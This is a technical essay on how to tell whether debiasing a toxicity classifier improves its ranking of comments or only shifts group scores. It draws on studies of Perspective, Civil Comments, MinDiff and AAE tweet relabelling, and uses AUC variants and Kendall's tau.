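An auditor with labelled comments can calculate both error gaps from the verdicts alone, and if a site acts on every verdict, these are the gaps its users experience. But the auditor first has to check that the verdicts help distinguish toxic comments from non-toxic ones. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows mathematically that a classifier whose flagged and unflagged cases are about equally likely to be positive tends to have small gaps in its error rates, because it makes its mistakes indiscriminately.

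*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses data in which 56 older language models answered "True" or "False" when asked whether comments from Civil Comments were toxic. Half of the 2,000 comments mentioned Black people and half mentioned white people, and 29.4% were toxic. OPT-66B flagged comments about the two groups at rates only 0.2 percentage points apart, but it apparently called nearly everything toxic, since its accuracy was 29.5%, almost exactly what a program would get by answering "True" every time. Two models with an accuracy of about 59% had gaps of 5.1 and 7.4 points, so choosing the model with the smallest gap would have meant choosing a much less accurate one.

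Verdicts can sometimes show that one moderation service is better than another. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged fewer harmless statements than Amazon's and also missed fewer hateful ones. Greater leniency can't explain both results, because it reduces wrongful flags but increases misses. When one service has the lower FPR and the other the lower FNR, as with Perspective and OpenAI, the verdicts alone don't show which better separates hateful statements from harmless ones.

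The error rates do set limits on AUC, however. A flagged toxic comment must have a higher hidden score than an unflagged harmless one, and an unflagged toxic comment must have a lower score than a flagged harmless one. The order within the remaining pairs is unknown, so AUC lies between (1 − FNR)(1 − FPR) and 1 − FNR × FPR. We can calculate these limits from the ToxiGen error rates and compare them with the AUC that Hartmann and colleagues measured from the scores.

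| Service | Lowest possible AUC | Measured AUC | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Perspective | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Amazon | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Microsoft | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Google | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The limits are wide, especially for Perspective, which flagged so few statements that its verdicts barely constrain how it could have ranked the rest. The same reasoning applies to comparisons between a group and its background. In the forty-comment example, verdicts at a threshold of 0.7 show only that BPSN AUC is between 0.56 and 0.94; the actual value is 0.875.

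A verdict also doesn't show how close a comment came to the threshold. Achara and Chhabra had a language model paraphrase political comments from Reddit. Of the comments OpenAI's service had flagged, it flagged only 35% again once they were paraphrased. Achara and Chhabra checked 100 harmful Reddit comments by hand and judged that paraphrasing had made only 16 of them harmless. Many of the originals may have scored just above 0.5, or the paraphrases may have lost the swearwords that the service relied on. Scores from before and after paraphrasing would help distinguish these explanations.

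An auditor who can change the prompt can learn more by running several policies, from lenient to strict, on the same labelled comments. Each policy gives one FPR and one FNR for the group and one of each for the background, so the results together form a rough threshold sweep. If the policies differ only in strictness, every comment that the model flags under a strict policy should also be flagged under a more lenient one. Suppose the model flags 100 comments under a lenient policy and 60 under a strict one, and 15 of the 60 are not among the 100. Unless repeated runs of the same policy vary that much, the new wording has changed how the model ranks the comments as well as the threshold.

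## Whether a debiased model has learned or only moved its scores

A developer who claims to have made a classifier less biased can support the claim by reporting each group's subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC, measured on the same labelled comments before and after the change. Subgroup AUC rises if the classifier gets better at separating toxic from non-toxic comments that mention the group. If the change lowers only the scores of comments that mention the group, subgroup AUC stays the same and BPSN AUC rises. Lowering all scores equally changes none of the three.

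A group shift can also lower BNSP AUC, which is a sign of missed abuse. In the forty-comment example, subtracting 0.30 from the group's scores raises BPSN AUC from 0.875 to 1.0 and lowers BNSP AUC from 1.0 to 0.98. The drop in BNSP AUC is small, but at a threshold of 0.5 the software would now miss four of the ten toxic comments about the group. So the developer should also report the group's FNR at the thresholds that customers use.

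### Perspective versions 1 and 6

In April 2018, a critic of Perspective wrote that Jigsaw had lowered the scores in Perspective's public demo across the board without fundamentally changing the model, and had started to label text below a certain score "not toxic". The claim appears in an update to ConceptNet's 2017 blog post *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, which lists earlier scores from the demo, such as 37% for "Christianity is a major world religion" and 66% for the same sentence about Islam. If the claim is right, the sentence about Islam still outscored the one about Christianity, and the label hid the difference when both fell below the cutoff. But the post gives no scores from after the change, and its author admits to having got some details of Perspective wrong.

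Better evidence comes from Borkan and colleagues, who compared the sixth version of Perspective's toxicity model with the first. Jigsaw built version 6 using the remedy from the Wikipedia experiment, adding harmless text that contained words like "gay". The table shows results for some of the terms in the 77,000 template sentences, with version 1 before the arrow and version 6 after it. The last two columns show the average equality gaps.

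| Term | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Harmless gap | Toxic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 → 1.0 | 0.43 → 0.91 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.33 → 0.29 |
| gay | 0.98 → 1.0 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.48 → 0.47 | 0.31 → 0.35 |
| lesbian | 0.99 → 1.0 | 0.67 → 0.98 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.47 → 0.41 | 0.27 → 0.21 |
| transgender | 0.99 → 1.0 | 0.93 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 1.0 | 0.41 → 0.32 | 0.12 → 0.09 |
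| black | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.99 → 1.0 | 0.98 → 1.0 | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.11 → 0.12 |

A uniform lowering of scores can't explain the increases in BPSN AUC. A group shift doesn't seem to explain the increase for "gay" either, because it would have reduced the toxic gap, which grew slightly from 0.31 to 0.35. This suggests that version 6 separates toxic from harmless "gay" sentences better, although subgroup AUC had little room to rise because the templates are so simple that version 1 already had 0.98. For "homosexual" and "lesbian", the toxic gap shrank a little, so a small group shift may have contributed.

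Harmless sentences containing "gay" scored higher than about 98% of other harmless sentences in version 1 and 97% in version 6, so the harmless gap for the word barely changed. By version 6, most of these sentences no longer scored higher than toxic sentences about other groups, but a site with a low threshold could still have flagged them far more often than other harmless sentences.

Templates leave little room for subgroup AUC to improve, so real comments are a better test. Borkan and colleagues looked separately at comments under 100 characters, because most of the extra training text Jigsaw had added was short. In version 1, the scores of short harmless comments about homosexuality overlapped almost completely with those of short toxic ones. In version 6, the harmless comments scored lower, and subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC and the harmless gap all improved. This is the best evidence that the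 remedy taught the model something about these comments rather than just shifting their scores.

The groups that Jigsaw left out serve as a rough control. Jigsaw added no extra harmless training text for short comments about Black and Asian people, and results on those comments did not improve. That makes it more likely that the added text, rather than some other difference between the two versions, caused the gains elsewhere.

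Much less changed across comments of all lengths. Borkan and colleagues suggest that the remedy may not have carried over to longer comments, where version 1 was already less biased. In slides from 2019, Conversation AI researchers described the results as "real improvement" on the templates and "mixed results" on real data.

Without human labels, nobody can apply this test to the later drop in scores that Pozzobon and colleagues found. Anyone with labelled comments can still run it on the current model until Jigsaw closes the service.

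### Reweighting and Group DRO on Civil Comments

Surana's study of Civil Comments has the clearest example of debiasing that mostly moved scores. Surana trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 of the comments and tested it on another 20,000. For training, comments were in the same group if they had the same label, toxic or harmless, and the same first-mentioned identity. Surana compared three ways of training:

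- Ordinary training minimises the average error over all comments, so the background, which is about nine tenths of the data, has the most influence.
- Reweighting multiplies each comment's error by *N*/(*G* × *n*), where *N* is the number of comments, *G* the number of groups and *n* the size of the comment's own group. With 160,000 comments and 20 groups, a comment in a group of 800 would count ten times, and one in a group of 80,000 would count a tenth. Surana capped the weights at 50.
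- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) adjusts the weights during training. After each batch of comments, it multiplies a group's weight by exp(0.001 × *L*), where *L* is the group's current error. After 1,000 batches, an error of 2 would have multiplied the weight by 7.4 and an error of 0.1 by only 1.1, so the model has to attend to the groups it handles worst.

The table gives the results for comments that mention white people, the identity that Surana reports in the most detail. The error gap here combines false positives and false negatives.

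| | Ordinary | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Error gap at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.217 | 0.205 |
| Mean score of harmless comments | 0.214 | 0.129 | 0.253 |
| Harmless comments above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| Harmless comments above 0.99 | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| AUC on all test comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |

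Subgroup AUC for these comments was 0.763 with ordinary training, and Surana reports that neither of the other methods changed it. Reweighting raised BPSN AUC by about 0.10 and lowered BNSP AUC by about 0.12. BPSN AUC improved for all eight identities tested, and BNSP AUC fell for all four that had enough toxic comments to measure it. Surana concludes that both methods changed how groups rank against each other without improving the order within a group.

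A developer who looked only at average scores would have misjudged Group DRO. It raised the mean score of harmless comments about white people from 0.214 to 0.253, but BPSN AUC also went up, so the scores of toxic background comments must have risen by more.

The improvement in BPSN AUC hardly helped decisions at the 0.5 threshold. With reweighting, the error gap grew for comments about white people, Black people, women and men, and shrank for those about Muslims, Christians and gay people. Many of these changes are tiny in absolute terms. For comments about white people, the increase from 0.199 to 0.217 amounts to about five of 276 comments.

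### A tail of high scores

Surana is most concerned about the harmless comments that received very high scores. Judging by the percentages in the table, about 183 harmless comments were about white people. One of them scored above 0.9 after ordinary training, and 19 did after reweighting. "His skin is white like the Clintons" rose from 0.91 to 0.99, and a comment about how often the police shoot white and Black people rose from 0.68 to 0.99. A site that automatically removes everything above 0.9 would have deleted only the first of these after ordinary training, but both after reweighting.

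The original and reweighted models' scores may be on different scales. Reweighting lowered the scores of most harmless comments and raised a few that were already high, which would also happen if a developer stretched the scores away from the middle without changing their order. Surana could have checked for this by setting each model's threshold so that it flagged the same share of all comments, then counting the harmless comments about white people that each model flagged.

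Some of the mistakes may also come from debatable labels. One of Surana's examples refers to "Nazi scum" in Charlottesville, and another tells someone to "taste trash". Both are labeled harmless because fewer than half of the raters called them toxic, but a model that gives them high scores isn't obviously wrong.

### Calibration and abstention

To check calibration, Surana sorted comments into 15 score ranges and averaged the differences between each range's average score and its share of toxic comments. With ordinary training, this calibration error was 0.010 for the background. It was higher for every identity, with the increase ranging from 0.029 for women to 0.134 for Jewish people. Surana calls this a hidden fairness violation.

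Much of it is probably due to small samples. Even a perfectly calibrated model has some calibration error, because the share of toxic comments in each score range varies by chance, and it varies more when there are fewer comments. If half of a group's comments fell in the lowest range and the rest were spread evenly over the others, a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of about 0.10 on 83 comments and 0.04 on 566. Surana measured 0.144 on the 83 comments about Jewish people and 0.039 on the 566 about women. The confidence intervals don't correct for this, because Surana computed them by resampling the same comments.

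After reweighting, calibration for comments about white people differed from the background by 0.232, up from 0.077. For comments about Black people, the difference rose from 0.085 to 0.230. Chance can't explain these increases. Group DRO removed the differences between groups, but only by making calibration bad everywhere, with an error of 0.118 for the background.

Surana also tried temperature scaling, a standard fix that divides all logits by one number. The best number was 1 for all three models, so the scaling left their scores unchanged.

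Poor calibration matters if a site lets the software decide only when it is confident and sends the other comments to a moderator. Surana measured confidence as the score or one minus the score, whichever was larger. The table shows the results for ordinary training as the software decides on fewer comments.

| Share decided by the software | Error rate, all comments | Error gap, white people | Error gap, Muslims |
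|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 0.199 | 0.093 |
| 90% | 2.41% | 0.131 | 0.022 |
| 80% | 1.26% | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 70% | 0.75% | 0.114 | 0.037 |

Leaving the uncertain comments to moderators prevented most mistakes overall, but much of the gap for white people remained. Deferring these comments helped less after reweighting. With Group DRO, the error rate rose as the model decided fewer comments, so the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

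Surana attributes the remaining gap to harmless comments with high scores. That doesn't fit well with the results of ordinary training, which put only one harmless comment about white people above 0.9. If the software decided only comments above 0.9 or below 0.1, nearly all of its remaining mistakes about white people would be toxic comments scored below 0.1. Moderators would miss that abuse, but the site would delete almost no harmless comments about white people.

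### Why separate thresholds hardly helped

Surana also gave each identity its own threshold, choosing the value between 0.1 and 0.9 that gave the smallest error gap on a separate set of comments. On the test set, the gap for white people went from 0.199 to 0.197. The gap grew from 0.093 to 0.112 for Muslims and from 0.036 to 0.047 for women, and shrank slightly for Christians and men.

Surana's explanation is that thresholds can correct a constant shift in scores but not a tail of confident errors. To let through a harmless comment that scores 0.99, a site would need a threshold above 0.99 for the whole group, and would then publish nearly all the toxic comments about that group. The search couldn't test such a threshold because it stopped at 0.9.

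This describes the reweighted model well, but Surana tested the thresholds on the ordinarily trained model, which had almost no such tail. For that model, the more likely reason is the subgroup AUC of 0.763. In nearly a quarter of pairs, a harmless comment about white people scored higher than a toxic one, so every threshold produces many false positives or many false negatives. Chance probably contributed too, since the increase for Muslims is about five comments out of 247.

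The groups in the study are small. The test set had 276 comments about white people, 247 about Muslims, 146 about Black people, 129 about gay people and 83 about Jewish people. By the usual formula, a subgroup AUC of 0.763 on the comments about white people has a standard error of about 0.03. Comparing two models on the same comments is more precise, but an AUC described as "unchanged" could still have risen or fallen modestly.

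Surana used a single type of model, and the confidence intervals don't reflect how much results vary between training runs. Group DRO may not have had a fair test, because 83% of the weight meant for groups the model handled poorly went to the background. Still, BPSN and BNSP AUC moved in opposite directions, and the changes are large and consistent enough that a shift in scores between groups is the best explanation for most of what reweighting did.

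*UNMASK (2026)* similarly interprets its debiasing results on Civil Comments. On this interpretation, as a method suppresses the link between identity and toxicity more strongly, the model flags fewer harmless comments about an identity but misses more abuse aimed at that identity.

Its main measure for Civil Comments can't show whether a model has learned or only moved its scores. The comments are divided into 16 cells by identity and label, and the measure is the accuracy in the worst cell. The best debiasing method raised that from 55.7% to 72.1% for the language model RoBERTa. But changing the threshold can also raise worst-cell accuracy, without any change to the model. Among the forty comments, the worst cell at a threshold of 0.5 is the group's harmless comments, with 50% right. At 0.65 that cell is still the worst, but 70% are right.

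### MinDiff and the scores of harmless comments

Google's MinDiff aims for equal scores across groups during training. It grew out of work by Beutel and colleagues on a classifier that penalised one group of users too often. Prost and Beutel explain in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) that group thresholds require knowing every user's group, while MinDiff needs that information only for a sample of the training data.

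Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, set out the method. They add a penalty to the ordinary training error:

total error = ordinary error + λ × MMD

Here λ is the penalty's weight, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how much the scores of harmless content differ between the group and the background. It uses a similarity between two scores, *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/*l*²), with *l* = 0.1. The similarity is 1 for equal scores and close to 0 for scores that are far apart. MMD is the average similarity within the group, plus the average within the background, minus twice the average between the two.

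If every harmless background comment scored 0.20 and every harmless group comment 0.60, MMD would be almost exactly 2. Moving the group's comments to 0.25 would reduce it to 0.44, and moving them to 0.20 would reduce it to 0. An earlier version of MinDiff penalised only the correlation between scores and group membership. MMD also responds to differences in the shape of the two distributions. When the distributions are identical, the false positive rates are equal at every threshold.

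The penalty Prost and Beutel describe covers only non-harmful comments, so a shift in a group's scores that makes the classifier miss more abuse could also reduce the penalty. The ordinary error term discourages such a shift, but how strongly depends on λ and on how many toxic comments about the group are in the data. Prost and Beutel write that false negative rates should be equal as well, but their penalty doesn't measure them.

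Prost and colleagues compared the two versions of MinDiff in a Google product. The protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD. They set the threshold so that both models caught the same share of harmful items, so a uniform lowering of scores can't explain the difference. A shift in one group's scores relative to the other's still could, because the MMD model could have caught fewer harmful items from the protected group and more from the majority. The paper doesn't report AUC or false negative rates by group, so we can't tell from the published figures whether the model learned anything.

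They also tested both penalties on census data, predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. With the correlation penalty at its strongest, the gap in false positive rates between men and women fell from 0.14 to 0.02, and accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. Only about 24% of people in the data have a high income, so a program that predicted a low income for everyone would have no gap and would be right about 76% of the time. MMD brought the gap below 0.01 with accuracy above 83%, so it clearly preserved much of the model's ability to predict income. Accuracy at one threshold can't show whether MMD added to that ability.

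### Debiased training against relabelling

If raters wrongly labelled harmless tweets as toxic, a developer can correct the labels instead of changing the training method. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches using RoBERTa and 86,000 tweets. Its dialect tests use tweets in African American English and tweets by Black and white authors.

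In debiased training, the classifier was trained alongside a simple model whose only input was the estimated dialect, and the simple model was then discarded. The idea is that the classifier gains less from learning what the simple model already covers. Filtering kept a third of the training tweets, for example those that were hardest or easiest for a model to learn.

To relabel tweets, the researchers had the language model GPT-3 rewrite them from African American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier classified the rewritten version as harmless, they changed the label. They changed 954 of the 8,260 tweets in the dialect that were labelled toxic. The researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

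| | FPR, African American English | F1, all test tweets | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 92.3 | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 92.3 | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 92.6 | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Easiest third | 19.5% | 91.9 | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 91.6 | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The last two columns come from a separate set of tweets whose authors had reported their race, and those tweets have no toxicity labels. Zhou and colleagues conclude that relabelling works better than debiasing a model trained on biased labels.

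The table shows that lower scores alone can't explain all the differences. The relabelled model flags more tweets by white authors than the model trained on the hardest third, but fewer by Black authors. If both models ranked tweets in the same order as the ordinary model and only gave them lower scores, the one that flagged more tweets by white authors would have to flag at least as many by Black authors. So at least one of them ranks the tweets differently. But a shift in the scores of tweets in African American English could explain the results for relabelling, and Zhou and colleagues report neither AUC nor the share of toxic tweets in the dialect that each model missed.

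In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with individual words, F1 partly shows whether a debiased model has learned or only moved its scores. When false positives and F1 both fall, the model must be missing more toxic tweets. Debiased training aimed at swearwords cut the FPR on tweets with swearwords from 64.7% to 43.7%, while F1 on those tweets dropped from 97.3 to 87.9. Training on the easiest third of the data cut the FPR on tweets with neutral identity words from 10.2% to 5.9%, and F1 dropped from 89.8 to 86.8. Zhou and colleagues found this second reduction in false positives surprising, because identity words and toxicity occur together more often in the easiest third than in the full data. The reduction would make sense if the model had become less likely to label tweets with these words toxic, whether or not they were.

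Subgroup AUC wouldn't have settled the dialect question, because the test labels have the same problem as the training labels. A model loses AUC when it correctly gives a low score to a harmless tweet labelled toxic. Zhou and colleagues make this point about F1 and recommend recruiting speakers of African American English to label the data. Without such labels on the test tweets, a better model can have a lower subgroup AUC.

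### Training on altered false positives

In *Debiasing by obfuscating with 007-classifiers promotes fairness in multi-community settings*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) collect harmless tweets that the classifier wrongly flagged. They replace words in each tweet with randomly chosen ones, starting with the word that matters most to the label a second classifier gives the tweet, until that label changes. They call the second classifier a "007-classifier" because it helps to disguise the text. They then add the altered tweets to the training data and retrain the original classifier.

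Their groups are tweets in four estimated dialects, and they define bias as the average FPR of the dialects with high rates minus the average FPR of the others. A remedy also must not raise the FPR for anyone or reduce F1 by more than 5% for either set of dialects. This excludes an older method that cut the bias by 95% on one dataset but also cut F1 by 38% for the dialects with high FPRs, presumably because the classifier had almost stopped flagging tweets. With their own method, 48 of 60 combinations of model, dataset and 007-classifier passed, reducing bias by 8.2% on average.

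Reductions of that size could easily come from a slightly more lenient classifier. In one typical case, the FPR fell from 20.7% to 18.5% for the dialects with high rates and from 9.5% to 8.6% for white-aligned English. Both rates fell by about a tenth, and so did the gap between them. F1 rose by 0.2%, but a small increase in the threshold often leaves F1 nearly unchanged. Adding only harmless examples to the training data would probably also make a classifier more lenient.

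Shrestha and Srinivasan report no AUC, so their results don't show whether the new model learned or only shifted some groups' scores, or lowered all scores uniformly. They could have raised the original classifier's threshold until its overall FPR matched the new one's, then compared the two classifiers' gaps and missed toxic tweets. A control like Dixon and colleagues', with the same number of ordinary harmless texts added, would have shown whether the altered tweets had any effect of their own.

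### Changes in the order within a group

An unchanged subgroup AUC can hide a lot of movement. A model could put some pairs of comments in the right order and others in the wrong order, and end up with the same AUC. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, measure this movement directly, using data about people instead of comments. They rank the members of a group by their scores before and after debiasing and compute Kendall's tau:

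τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means the order is unchanged, and 0 means half of the pairs have reversed. The table gives some of their results on census data, where the task is again to predict who has a high income. The selection rate is the share of people for whom the model predicts a high income.

| | τ, women / men | AUC, women / men | Gap in selection rates | Overall selection rate |
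|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.811 / 0.826 | 26 points | 24.7% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.780 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.843 | 9 points | 16.1% |
| Learning fair representations | 0.002 / 0.034 | 0.501 / 0.508 | 0.5 points | 0.5% |
| Group thresholds | 1 / 1 | 0.811 / 0.826 | 0.5 points | 16.7% |

Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict people's sex and penalises the first model when those predictions are right. It reversed the order of about a tenth of the pairs within each sex, and AUC improved for both sexes, so on this data the model seems to have learned something. Learning fair representations re-encodes the data to remove information about sex. It almost closed the gap in selection rates, but it put people in an almost random order and predicted a high income for hardly anyone. Group thresholds closed the gap just as well without changing the order.

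Goethals and colleagues prove that the best fair decisions need only a different threshold for each group if bias in the data never puts two members of the same group in the wrong order. The proof assumes that the original scores are as accurate as the available data allow and that any remaining error comes from that bias. Reordering people within a group makes sense only if the bias has distorted their order. They therefore recommend retraining methods only when these improve the ranking within groups, or when the law or missing data rules out group thresholds.

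Toxicity classifiers usually don't meet the first assumption. A subgroup AUC of 0.763 leaves plenty of room for improvement, and changing the thresholds can't raise it. Goethals and colleagues also assume that the labels are correct. On tweets like those of Zhou and colleagues, where the labels may be wrong, a fall in AUC within a group would not necessarily mean the model had become worse.

A developer needs both τ, which measures how much the order of a group's comments has changed, and subgroup AUC, which measures how well that order separates toxic comments from the rest. If τ is 1, the model has only moved the group's scores. If τ is lower and subgroup AUC has risen, the new order is better. A lower τ with the same AUC may only reflect retraining, since two runs of the same training rarely produce identical rankings. Surana could check this for the comments about white people by comparing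 the change in order after reweighting with the change after a second run of ordinary training.
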